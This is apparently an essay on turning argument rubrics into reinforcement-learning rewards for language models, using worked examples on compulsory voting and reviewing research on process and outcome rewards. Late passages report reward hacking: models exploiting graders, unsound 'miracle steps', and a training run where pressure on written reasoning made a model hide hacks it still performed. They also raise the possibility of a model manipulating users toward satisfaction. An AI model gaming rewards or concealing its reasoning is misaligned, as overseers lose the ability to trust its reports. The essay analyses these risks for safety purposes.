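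In *Highlighting Effect*, Onoda, Miwa and Akita avoided this problem by showing each reader only one kind. They gave 100 Japanese undergraduates four short arguments each, taken from the 2009 materials. For 48 students, every argument had a claim and three supporting reasons. The other 52 saw the same claim and the same first reason, followed by a counterargument and a rebuttal. The rebuttal was the third supporting reason, but it opened with "however" instead of "in addition".

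| What the students rated | Three reasons | With rebuttal | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sentence: needless (1–5) | 2.20 | 2.70 | Yes |
| Third sentence: important (1–5) | 3.31 | 3.50 | Yes |
| Third sentence: persuasive (1–5) | 2.95 | 3.20 | Yes |
| Whole argument: persuasive (1–5) | 3.32 | 3.41 | No |
| Confidence, a week later, of having seen the first sentence (1–4) | 2.81 | 3.21 | Yes |

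Students found the same sentence more persuasive when it appeared as a rebuttal, but they did not find the whole argument significantly more persuasive. Part of the increase may be deserved, because a sentence that answers an objection does more than one that adds another reason. But a writer could produce the same effect without any new information by putting an objection in front of a reason they already had. Onoda and colleagues also suggest that rebuttals make the writer's own reasons easier to remember. A grader who compares several answers side by side is much like the readers in the 2009 study, and may favour rebuttals for the same reason.

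*Promoting Argument-Counterargument Integration in Students' Writing* (Nussbaum and Schraw, 2007) looks at ways to get students to integrate counterarguments rather than just insert them. Integrating a counterargument, as Reply B does and Reply A does not, means letting it affect the final position, for example by weighing it against the other reasons or adding a qualification.

The purpose of an argument seems to affect whether students anticipate objections. Felton, Crowell and Liu (2015), in *Arguing to Agree*, found that students who had argued with a partner to reach agreement more often cited claims that challenged their position and reconciled them with it. They also used more of the points their partners had raised. The researchers warn against relying too heavily on persuasive tasks to teach argument. The warning also applies to training a model, since rewarding it for winning readers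 over may encourage it to treat every objection as something to defeat.

One classroom experiment tested more directly whether the habit lasts. Students filled in argument diagrams before and during discussions of issues such as drug legalisation. Some diagrams included a box of critical questions, which probe an argument's weak points. Students who had the box gradually wrote more refutations related to those questions, and they continued to do so in an in-class essay without prompts. The effect did not carry over to a course paper on whistleblowing, although those students mentioned moral principles more explicitly there.

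Asking for objections makes writers include and answer more of them, and sometimes they keep doing it without being asked. The evidence that they also reason better is weaker. It is strongest where students had to work with specific questions or another person's objections, which a rubric that only requires a counterargument doesn't provide.

### Refuting objections persuades people

Advertisers and campaigners want to know whether to mention the other side at all. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, compared messages that ignored opposing arguments with messages that discussed them. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) reports the results separately for messages that refuted those arguments and messages that only mentioned them.

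Refuting opposing arguments was slightly more persuasive than ignoring them (an average correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies), while mentioning them without refuting them was slightly less persuasive than ignoring them (−0.05 across 65 studies). A correlation of 0.08 corresponds roughly to persuading 54 people out of 100 instead of 46. When later researchers pooled all 107 comparisons, the average was almost exactly zero, and they calculated that a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from about −0.28 to 0.27. Pooling hides the difference between refuting and mentioning, but the wide range is a reason not to expect a refutation to help every time.

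O'Keefe regards the findings as good news, because arguers who act responsibly by confronting objections don't usually become less persuasive. They are less reassuring when a model is rewarded for persuasiveness. The experiments varied how messages treated opposing arguments, not whether their conclusions were true, so they give no reason to think that refuting objections works only for true conclusions. A skilled advocate can find a beatable objection to almost any view, including a false one, and a model that learned to do this would become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

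A model rewarded for successful refutation would also have a reason to choose objections that are easy to answer, which Govier lists as one of an arguer's options. This would resemble the weak man described by Aikin and Casey, except that the target would be an imaginary critic of the model's own thesis. Requiring that a real critic could press the objection gives some protection, but not enough, since real critics make plenty of weak objections. The grader also has to check whether the model passed over a more damaging one.

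Careful reading should help. O'Keefe notes that people who think harder about a message respond more strongly to the difference between good and bad arguments. Expert ratings offer one way to test how well graders do this with objections.

### Automatic measures

Software can already check some of what it takes to anticipate an objection well. Rocha, Cozman and Villata (2026), in *Assessing the Minimal Dialectical Quality in Argumentation*, propose a standard that a text meets if it supports its main points with good arguments and effectively rebuts counterarguments "when these are present". Their system identifies the claims and premises in an essay and how they support or attack one another. It then estimates the strength of each argument, calculates the probability that the essay meets the standard, and compares that probability with a fixed threshold. The researchers found that the results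 aligned well with human judgments of essay quality.

The standard deliberately uses only what is in the text, so the system needs no outside knowledge and does no fact-checking. This makes the standard less subjective, and the system can at least penalise an essay that raises an objection without answering it. But the system can't determine whether a real critic would press an objection or whether the essay omits the most damaging one. Rocha and colleagues extend an earlier classification of argument quality that includes a more demanding criterion, global sufficiency, which also requires the text to anticipate and rebut potential counterarguments.

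The minimal standard might even discourage a model from raising objections if it were the only reward, because an essay that mentions none has nothing to rebut. Reply A could plausibly improve its score by deleting the objection about freedom and keeping the remark about a healthy democracy as a supporting reason.

A separate line of research tests whether models can find an argument's weak points by asking them to generate critical questions that expose its assumptions or challenge its reasoning. Researchers built a dataset of about 5,000 hand-annotated questions of this kind and used it to test eleven language models without giving them worked examples. The task was difficult for the models, though newer ones may do better. Of the automatic scoring methods tested, those that compared a model's questions with reference questions agreed best with human judgments. Such methods may undervalue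 a good question that is missing from the references.

Critical questions could supply some of what the minimal standard leaves out, because they come from the argument and not from the reply. For the argument about compulsory voting, a useful question is whether the new voters would punish a government that neglected the poor. A grader could check whether each reply addresses this question, and would find that only B does.

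## When do clear theses and precise distinctions help an argument?

A grader has to know about objections that the text leaves out to judge whether a writer has answered the most damaging one. Theses and distinctions look much easier to grade because they are usually visible on the page. They tend to follow phrases like "I will argue that" and "it is important to distinguish". Anyone could find both a thesis and a distinction in Reply A within seconds.

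Finding a clear thesis or a precise distinction in an argument doesn't show that it helps the argument. The *Rubric for philosophy courses at APU-SAS* has a separate category for the thesis, in which an A requires "a clear thesis, stated with brevity and precision". The rubric mostly covers support under another heading, so only the two lowest grades in the thesis category mention an argument that fails to support the thesis. "Voting should be compulsory" could therefore earn a top mark as a thesis regardless of the argument that followed.

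### What a thesis has to do

A useful thesis excludes something and claims exactly what the argument supports. Everyone in the debate could accept "Compulsory voting raises difficult questions about freedom and equality." Reply A's thesis does better, because people who prefer voluntary voting have to reject it. But the reasons Reply A gives don't support its thesis, since a critic could accept them all and still oppose compulsion.

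In *Guidelines on Writing a Philosophy Paper*, Pryor tells students to make a small point and defend it well, because papers that attempt too much fill up with barely explained claims. Pryor also allows the thesis to change. A writer who cannot answer an objection to the view they set out to defend can argue instead that the view is plausible but faces a problem its defenders have not solved. This is still a thesis, since it would be false if the objection were easy to answer.

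Reply B fits its thesis to its argument in this way, though not perfectly. It concludes that the argument about the poor justifies compulsory voting "only where most" of the new voters would vote in their own interest. A hurried reader could easily mistake this claim about one argument for a claim about where voting should be compulsory, which B gives no argument for. "Most" is also too strong, since a large minority voting that way would matter too. The objection supports the less tidy conclusion that the more new voters fill in their ballots at random, the weaker this argument for compulsion is.

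### What a distinction has to do

A distinction helps when it changes the verdict on a premise or case. Pryor's example is the argument that killing a fetus is wrong because a fetus is a person and killing persons is wrong. If "person" means any living human organism, it is easy to accept that a fetus is a person, but controversial that killing persons is always wrong. If "person" means a being capable of rational thought and self-awareness, the claim about killing is more plausible, but it is doubtful that a fetus qualifies. The argument looks strong only to a reader who shifts between the two meanings. Once someone separates them, the author has to pick one and defend the premise it puts in doubt. Millgram, in *Writing Advice*, says that blurriness is often why a writer doesn't notice that an argument is defective or missing.

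If you delete Reply A's distinction between rights and duties, every other claim in the reply is just as plausible. The same distinction could be useful against an opponent who argues that voting is a right and that the state therefore can't force anyone to do it. A defender could reply that the conclusion doesn't follow, because something can be both a right and a duty, as schooling is for children in many countries. A grader who looks only at the sentence that draws the distinction can't tell the two cases apart.

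Reply A would have gained more from separating a duty to turn up at the polls from a duty to support a candidate, the distinction behind allowing blank ballots.

### Barring the contested word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to tell whether a distinction has settled anything. He begins with a story from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west. He doesn't if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, behind it and on its other side, because the squirrel faces him throughout. People who accept this distinction have nothing left to argue about. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties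 disagree about what a word means.

Often nobody can say exactly what a contested word means, so Chalmers suggests that the parties stop using it and try to state at least part of their disagreement in other terms. If they can, and the new disagreement isn't also about words, the original dispute had some substance; otherwise, it was probably verbal. For example, people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may struggle to find anything they disagree about once they give up the word "planet".

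Two people might disagree about whether free will is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. The one who thinks they are compatible defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants, while the other defines it as the ability to ultimately originate one's choices. Chalmers would have them drop the word "freedom" and call these abilities freedom₁ and freedom₂.

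They may now discover that one of them thinks moral responsibility requires freedom₂ and the other thinks freedom₁ is enough. In that case they have a real disagreement about responsibility, which they can check by repeating the procedure on "moral responsibility". Or they may agree that freedom₁ supports a limited kind of responsibility, and that only freedom₂ could support the kind that would make people deserve retributive punishment. If they also agree on all other such questions, they were only arguing about which ability should have the name. Chalmers thinks the outcome depends on who is arguing. The dispute may be substantive between P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson, and verbal between J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom.

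The method has exceptions. Sometimes the word itself matters, as when a court must decide whether an act counts as murder. And if a language had only one moral word, "good", two people who gave it up could no longer state their moral disagreement, even though they still disagreed. Chalmers expects such cases to be rare in English and limited to words for especially basic concepts.

Calling a dispute verbal is also a strong claim. Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if the diagnosis is right, the parties should declare the dispute over. A mistaken diagnosis would end an argument that ought to continue. This matters for training because "it depends what you mean by freedom" is an easy template to produce, looks like a precise distinction, and fits almost any philosophical question. Chalmers's method also requires the writer to say what the parties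 would still disagree about if they stopped using the word, which is much harder to fake.

### Can a writer be precise too early?

Timothy Williamson is probably the strongest advocate of precision in recent philosophy. Auerbach's *Stanley Cavell and Timothy Williamson* quotes a long passage from his essay "Must Do Better", in which Williamson argues that precision is a risk rather than a form of caution, because it makes a writer's mistakes easy for others to find. "Vague statements are the hardest to convict of error", he writes. His example is the theory of truth, where correct general claims often differ only subtly from claims that logicians can prove wrong. He adds that when standards are unclear, charismatic authorities decide which arguments succeed, and students can't learn to judge for themselves. A model in training would be in a similar position to those students if its grader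 rewarded whatever sounded deep.

Precision exposes errors only if someone looks for them. In *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better*, Restall (2025) argues that, partly because of Williamson's unusual views about logic and meaning, his method led him to surprising conclusions, including that everything that exists does so necessarily. Although this criticizes Williamson's results, it fits his account of why precision is valuable, because Restall can name the assumptions to reject.

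Auerbach sides against Williamson and with the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who wanted to return grand ideas such as certainty and reality to the settings where people ordinarily use them. In Auerbach's view, each of us knows only a small part of the language and culture that give our words meaning, so any account of what they mean will be inexact in practice. A philosopher who insists on exactness will end up studying whatever can be made exact. The blog post *Power vs Precision* also accepts that vagueness and abstraction have advantages, though its author had argued for more precision. It adds that people should understand why they normally speak as loosely as they do before trying to change it.

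I find the worry most convincing when a writer defines a term at the start. Someone who opens an essay by defining freedom as the ability to do what one wants has nearly settled whether freedom is compatible with determinism before discussing it.

Chalmers's method avoids this problem because the parties only have to stop using the contested word, not define it, and they need precision only where they still disagree.

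A writer can also commit to a thesis too early. Pryor tells students to outline their argument before drafting, and estimates that the outline is at least 80 percent of the work, but also expects three or four drafts and allows the thesis to change along the way. So the thesis that opens a good paper is often one of the last things its author settled. If a model writes its thesis before doing any reasoning, it commits to a position before considering any objection, and the rest of its answer may just defend that position.

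### Where the virtues conflict

Teachers tend to like bold theses. McGill University's *Writing papers in philosophy* tells students that many teachers think most highly of papers that take clear positions. In a style sheet for students at Dickinson College, the philosopher Crispin Sartwell describes grading thirty papers with a headache and reviving when he reaches one with a bold or counter-intuitive stance. But a bold thesis is a mistake when the evidence is evenly balanced. Pryor says that a paper may conclude that two positions are about equally strong, provided the writer defends that conclusion like any other. In principle, this removes much of the conflict between boldness and accuracy. In practice, a grader has to tell a defended judgement of balance from a refusal to decide, and may still enjoy the bold paper more.

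Answering more objections leaves less room for each answer and for the main argument. Pryor advises concentrating on the strongest objections and prefers one or two well-developed points to an "impenetrable jungle".

Charity can make a criticism less decisive. If Reply B had supplied the weaker premise that Johnson's rule recommends, its objection about random ballots would have weakened the original argument without defeating it, and its thesis would have been less striking. To counter the temptation to read uncharitably, Pryor tells writers to read their opponents generously but to write as if their own reader were "lazy, stupid, and mean". A grader who reads like this imagined reader won't supply the connections that Reply A leaves out.

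### What a weighted sum hides

The usual way to combine the scores on a rubric is a weighted sum. If the grader gives each criterion a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the designer gives it a weight *w*, then

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Raising one score increases the reward by the same amount regardless of the other scores. A fourth objection therefore adds as much to the reward when it obscures the thesis as when it improves the text. The designer could add a criterion for focus, but the weights would then set the same trade-off between objections and focus for every question, although the right balance varies.

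The total score also hides which quality was sacrificed for the other. Suppose a clear thesis and good treatment of objections are worth up to 25 points each, and the evidence on some question is evenly balanced. A bold reply might score 25 for its thesis and 10 for objections, while a cautious reply scores 10 and 25. Both get 35, though the cautious reply suits the question better.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives some evidence of the harm this can do. Researchers trained a small language model on a weighted sum of medical criteria. Its score on detailed checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers also tested the reward on edited answers from the untrained model. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward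 by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Training with credit only for whole groups of the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and having the grader read the whole list and give one score recovered slightly more. The weighted sum improved quality on writing tasks, so the result may not carry over fully to philosophical essays.

Other researchers make some criteria depend on others. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, reduce the credit for a criterion when a condition it depends on is missing. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a stricter rule that gives no reward to an answer that fails any essential criterion. A designer could use either method to withhold credit from a distinction that affects no premise, or from a thesis that the argument doesn't support. Neither method determines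 how bold a thesis should be on a particular question, which a grader who scores the text as a whole can at least consider.

Giving the four virtues equal weights would not give them equal influence. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that a criterion's influence on the average reward depends on its weight multiplied by its "reward gain", the average score the grader gives to texts that meet the criterion minus the average for texts that don't. Suppose a grader gives an average of 0.9 to texts with a clear thesis and 0.1 to texts without one, but 0.55 to charitable texts and 0.45 to uncharitable ones. The gains are 0.8 and 0.1, so with equal weights a clear thesis counts eight times as much as charity. Increasing the weight on charity to compensate also magnifies the grader's errors about charity. When Fan and colleagues equalised the gains in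 one test, the share of answer groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%.

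## How does a rubric become a reward, and is it a process reward?

A weighted sum reduces a graded essay to one number, but training also depends on whether that number is high or low for the question. Most methods determine this by having the model answer the same question several times and comparing the scores. The best-known method is *Rubrics as Rewards*, in which Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained models on medical and scientific questions. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) write in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, also from Scale AI, that rubric-based training is becoming the default for open-ended tasks.

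### From a prompt to an update

Gunjal and colleagues used about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 scientific ones. A language model wrote a separate rubric for each prompt after reading a reference answer, with 7.5 criteria per rubric on average. One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 units, but the recommended starting dose is about 150. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to using the right formula, 5 to recommending about 150 units, and 4 to explaining why doctors correct only part of the problem at first.

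Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a prompt.
2. A grader, which in these experiments was the language model GPT-4o mini, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
3. A formula combines the verdicts into a reward.
4. The training procedure compares the 16 rewards and adjusts the model so that the better answers become more likely.

The formula is the weighted sum from the previous section, with each criterion scored 1 (met) or 0 (not met). Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria doesn't count for more than a prompt with seven. If the rubric's only criterion is that the answer matches a known correct one, the formula gives an ordinary outcome reward.

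Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. They also tried implicit aggregation, in which the grader reads the whole rubric, including labels such as "essential" and "optional", and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. Explicit aggregation lets a developer see which criteria earned the reward, but somebody has to choose the weights. A single score can reflect that an answer fails as a whole even though it meets several criteria, but nobody can see exactly how the grader balanced the criteria. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall.

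### Rewarding the two replies

Suppose a developer uses explicit aggregation with four yes-or-no criteria, one for each virtue, and the model writes four replies to the argument about compulsory voting, including Reply A and Reply B. The criteria are presence-based and fairly lenient, so the thesis can come anywhere and any description of someone else's argument counts as charity.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D |
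|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a thesis | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Raises an objection and responds to it | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Describes someone else's view or argument | 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Draws a labelled distinction | 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **1.0** | **0.8** | **0.6** | **0.4** |

Gunjal and colleagues updated their models with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the reply is above or below the rest of its group:

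advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean reward is 0.7. The rewards differ from it by 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, so the standard deviation is √0.05, or about 0.22. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.34 for Reply A, +0.45 for Reply B, −0.45 for Reply C and −1.34 for Reply D. The update makes the wording of A and B more likely and the wording of C and D less likely, with about three times as much weight on A as on B.

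At this stage the training still encourages Reply B, but that can change as the model improves its score. Suppose the model now writes three replies like A and one like B. The mean rises to 0.95 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.087. Each A-like reply has an advantage of about +0.58, while B has −1.73. B's reward is still 0.8, but the training now strongly discourages it because the other replies all include a labelled distinction. If all four replies are like A, their rewards are equal, so the group provides no signal and the rubric can't help the model improve on the template.

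Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point (Shan and Shao, 2026, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*). The penalty can slow the drift toward Reply A, but it doesn't depend on which reply is better argued.

### Results in medicine and science

*Rubrics as Rewards* mainly compared its methods with a model whose grader scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method did up to 31% better, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written criteria, and up to 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The smaller gain is more convincing because GPQA-Diamond has known correct answers. GPT-4o mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench answers, so some of the HealthBench gain may reflect this grader's biases.

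In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues also found some transfer. They trained a small model on rubrics derived from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents, and it improved on four reasoning tests not drawn from those documents, including two in mathematics.

Gunjal and colleagues did not test philosophy. The closest material in their medical set was 377 prompts on medical ethics, which is under 2% of the total. Some of their other comparisons are still relevant to a philosophy rubric. In one experiment they trained models on HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

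| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| One score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| One score, by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Reference answers made the model-written rubrics better, and philosophical questions have no agreed reference answers. Rubrics written without them still did much better than no rubric, which is encouraging. But the model that wrote those rubrics had probably learned a good deal of medicine, so it could often work out what a correct answer should contain. That would be harder for questions about free will.

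The researchers also tried giving every prompt the same short list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information. This did worse than writing criteria for each prompt, because the general list missed what particular questions required. A list of four argumentative virtues is general in the same way. "Answers an important objection" would probably need to become something like "considers whether the new voters would punish a government that neglected the poor" before a grader could use it well.

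### Three meanings of "process"

Researchers and teachers use "process" for different things, and a grader would need to see different material for each. Rewarding an essay for its argument sounds like rewarding a process because the reward ignores the conclusion, but whether it is a process reward depends on which meaning is used.

| What "process" refers to | What the grader sees | A question for the grader |
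|---|---|---|
| Steps of reasoning | Each step the model writes on the way to its answer | Does it follow that random ballots give parties no reason to court the poor? |
| Qualities of the finished text | The essay | Does the essay answer the objection about freedom? |
| Conduct over time | Successive drafts, or the turns of a conversation | Did the writer narrow the thesis because of the objection? |

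Machine-learning researchers usually use "process" to mean the steps of reasoning. The rubric for the four virtues judges qualities of the finished text, so it is a process reward only in the broader sense that it rewards how a model argues. A grader can't tell from the finished text how it was written. Reply B ends with a narrow thesis, but its writer may have begun with a broader one and given it up, or chosen the narrow one first and then looked for an objection that would fit.

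A developer could reward conduct by showing the grader two drafts and the objection raised between them. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, point out that the contrast between process and outcome applies to any sequence of actions, not only to reasoning. They also give a reason to judge actions one at a time, which is that an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could gain by steering them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people judge each action separately, later changes in the users don't add to that action's reward. Similarly, a model rewarded when its partner in a philosophical discussion ends up agreeing could gain by wearing the partner down. A grader who scored each contribution on its merits would give no credit for that.

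### Step-level reward in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome feedback on a language task, using school word problems with whole-number answers. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The question is how many masks he uses every two days. A model that had learned only from final answers correctly gave 12, but one of its steps was "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day". An outcome reward gives this solution full marks because the final answer is correct.

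Models that learned from final answers and models that imitated complete human solutions got a similar share of problems wrong (23.5% and 22.3%). But among the problems they got right, the models that learned from final answers made a reasoning mistake in 19.8% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the models that imitated solutions. Adding a learned grader that scored each step brought the imitating models' rate below 5%.

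To train one such grader, the researchers gave people a problem, a correct solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. The researchers trained another grader only to predict whether the final answer would be right. Its verdicts matched the human labels for individual steps more often (85%) than the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that mathematics is a favourable case for training on final answers, because a wrong step seldom leads to the right one. In other domains, bad conduct can produce a well-rated result, as when a model manipulates users into reporting more satisfaction.

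About six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made the same comparison at OpenAI with much harder problems. The researchers collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps. This time feedback on steps also gave clearly better final answers, and their best model solved 78% of a representative set of test problems.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) grades mathematical reasoning with rubrics. It studies correct answers that a model reached by unsound reasoning, such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. Some solutions contain a "miracle step", where the right answer appears without a derivation after the solution has gone nowhere for a while. When the researchers made the model answer problems where it had produced miracle steps, this time without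 any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems where the reasoning was unsound in other ways. The model had probably memorised some of the answers.

They then trained a model using a grader that applied a rubric for each problem to the whole solution. Miracle steps fell by 71%. On one set of competition problems, the share the model solved soundly at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

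Correct answers can still rest on poor reasoning. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports low-quality reasoning behind 66 of 996 correct answers. Its human raters gave up to seven points based on how many steps of a standard solution a model had covered, and deducted points for faults such as circular reasoning. *INSPIRE* (2026) uses a rubric that scores method, reasoning and the final answer separately. For method, a solution earns two points if its argument depends on a concrete example, but only one if the example merely illustrates the argument. A philosophy rubric could treat distinctions the same way, and Reply A's distinction would then lose credit.

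These results support rewarding more than the final answer, but the researchers could check the reasoning against mathematical rules and usually against a known solution.

### Why a philosophical step is harder to check

Step-level grading has spread beyond mathematics. *BioPRM* (2026) applies it to biology laboratory protocols and cites earlier work on scientific and medical reasoning. But *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic can establish whether a step is correct.

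A grader can check some philosophical steps in much the same way, by spotting a contradiction, an invalid inference or a misquoted author. For example, Reply B is that random ballots give no party a reason to court the poor. A grader can show with simple arithmetic that this reply is too weak to defeat the argument if 40% of the new voters cast considered votes.

The philosophers disagree about whether other steps are correct. Uesato and colleagues told their raters that a step is a major mistake if it is incorrect, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. Suppose an essay about compulsory voting says the state may restrict a freedom whenever this makes government fairer. A libertarian would call this step a mistake, but many egalitarians would not. The second half of the test doesn't help either, because it assumes somebody knows the correct solution.

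Researchers can also label steps without human raters by having a model finish a solution many times from a given step and counting how often it gets the right answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that when researchers train models to carry out tasks, it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so they have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. In philosophy there is no right answer to count, and counting popular conclusions instead would reward agreement with the consensus.

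Asking whether a step is easy to verify could make things worse. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step-level grading to several subjects, calls a step good if it is correct, appropriate, insightful and quick to verify, and bad if it would take extensive effort to verify. Reply A's remark that a right is something we may do and a duty something we must do is easy to verify. At worst, it would probably be labelled "OK" for being unnecessary. Reply B's claim that the argument depends on poor people voting in their own interest takes work to assess, and the earlier discussion of charity showed that a weaker premise would be enough. So a rule that is sensible for exam questions could favour Reply A's platitude over Reply B's claim, the most useful sentence in either reply.

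Dividing an essay into steps is also a problem. Shan and Shao note that step-level methods assume there is a meaningful way to do this. A concession can look like a mistake until the writer uses it three paragraphs later, and how central an objection is depends on the thesis, which may come at the end. A grader who has read only up to the current step can't judge either properly.

Even a good step grader is usually a model trained on imperfect labels. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on such a grader's scores can exploit its faults. Researchers have also observed this form of reward hacking with rubrics.

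### One score for a whole essay

A developer who can't reliably judge individual steps can instead score the essay as a whole, as GRPO with a rubric does. But the training procedure then applies the same reward to every word of the response, so the model learns little about which parts led to the score. Rezaei and colleagues call this the problem of credit assignment.

In the worked example, Reply A's advantage of +1.34 applies both to its well-chosen objection about freedom and to the phrase "their view deserves respect". Reply B's +0.45 applies equally to finding the hidden premise and to overstating how many self-interested voters the argument needs.

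Over thousands of prompts some of this evens out, because useful sentences tend to appear in better replies. But averaging works best for wording that appears often. "Some may object that" can occur in replies on any subject and be rewarded each time. The point about random ballots is useful only for questions about voting, so the model has far fewer chances to learn its value. The model would have to learn the general habit of looking for hidden premises, which takes different words in every essay. This gives a virtue template an advantage even if the grader scores the template and the real virtue equally.

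One alternative gives feedback on every word. Rezaei and colleagues show the rubric to a frozen copy of the model and train the original, which doesn't see the rubric, to predict the same next words as the copy. Across four small models this worked about as well as GRPO, with an average gain in medicine of 6.1 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for GRPO. But the feedback reflects what the copy would write after being shown the rubric, not which words made the argument better. If the rubric says "draws a distinction", the copy might just favour words that introduce one.

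The same research gives a reason for caution about rising scores. Before any training, one of the models met 33% of the medical criteria, and 78% when the researchers put the rubric in its prompt. Medical rubrics often contain much of the answer, as the one about sodium bicarbonate does, so part of this jump comes from giving the model answers. A rubric for the four virtues would give away less, but a model may still be able to raise its score a lot by learning what earns points, without getting any better at the subject.

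### Rewarding the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer could apply the rubric to that text too. This seems to be a way to learn whether a model really has the virtues its answer displays. For example, if the model writes "freedom is the easiest objection to answer, so I'll use that one", the grader could lower the model's reward.

The model may stop writing such things but keep choosing easy objections. Google saw a similar pattern in a small training run in which the model's written reasoning was an input to the reward. Wording related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

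The model talked less about cheating as the run went on, but signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, so it had not become more honest. In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacking less in the first run. That run was not part of any released model, and the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

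Developers can also expose written reasoning to the reward by mistake. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of one model's written reasoning to the reward and went unnoticed for a long time.

The mathematical studies also rewarded written reasoning, and got good results. But there the written solution was part of what people wanted, and a valid proof is valid however the model found it. The same is true of a philosophical argument intended for readers. In Google's run, the reward affected reasoning that the developers could otherwise have used to see what the model was doing. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model's written steps may not match its internal reasoning, particularly where the model might benefit from deception.

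A developer who wants to reward the four virtues therefore has a reason to grade only the finished essay. The model's private reasoning then remains useful for occasional checks, such as whether the model looked for the strongest objection or only for one it could beat. But the reward has to be based on a text the model wrote for its grader.

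## What did schools learn from the five-paragraph essay and from rubrics?

School pupils also write for a grader, and American schools have taught an easily graded form of essay for more than sixty years. Thomas Nunnally describes the usual version in *Breaking the Five-Paragraph-Theme Barrier* (1991). The first paragraph moves from a general remark to an explicit thesis and lists three supporting points. Each of the next three paragraphs restates one point and then develops it, usually in at least three sentences. The last paragraph repeats the thesis and the points.

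A pupil could write a five-paragraph essay on compulsory voting by stating that compulsion would raise turnout, help the poor and strengthen democracy, giving each claim a paragraph, and then repeating the claims in the conclusion. The essay would have a clear thesis, but it wouldn't have to mention anyone who disagrees, because the form doesn't require a paragraph on objections.

Scholars disagree about where the five-paragraph essay came from. In *Laying Our Burden Down*, Tremmel read work on teaching composition going back to 1897 and found teachers complaining about formulaic school "themes" long before anyone fixed the number of paragraphs at five. Victor Pudlowski published an early statement of the five-paragraph version, a "composition outline", in 1959. An article by Matthew Nunes, discussed in the blog post *The History of the Form Revisited*, questions the common view that the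 form grew out of writing instruction between 1870 and 1920. *Is the Five-Paragraph Essay History?* (Sawchuk, 2016) reports that some scholars trace it to classical rhetoric.

Another blog post, *Unessay and Standardized Testing*, reports Hunter Brimi's suggestion that the form began as a rubric for people marking statewide tests and then became the way pupils learned to write. Pudlowski's outline makes this origin doubtful, since most states introduced such tests later. But the tests may well have turned the form from one option among several into the standard.

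### Choosing the shape before the thought

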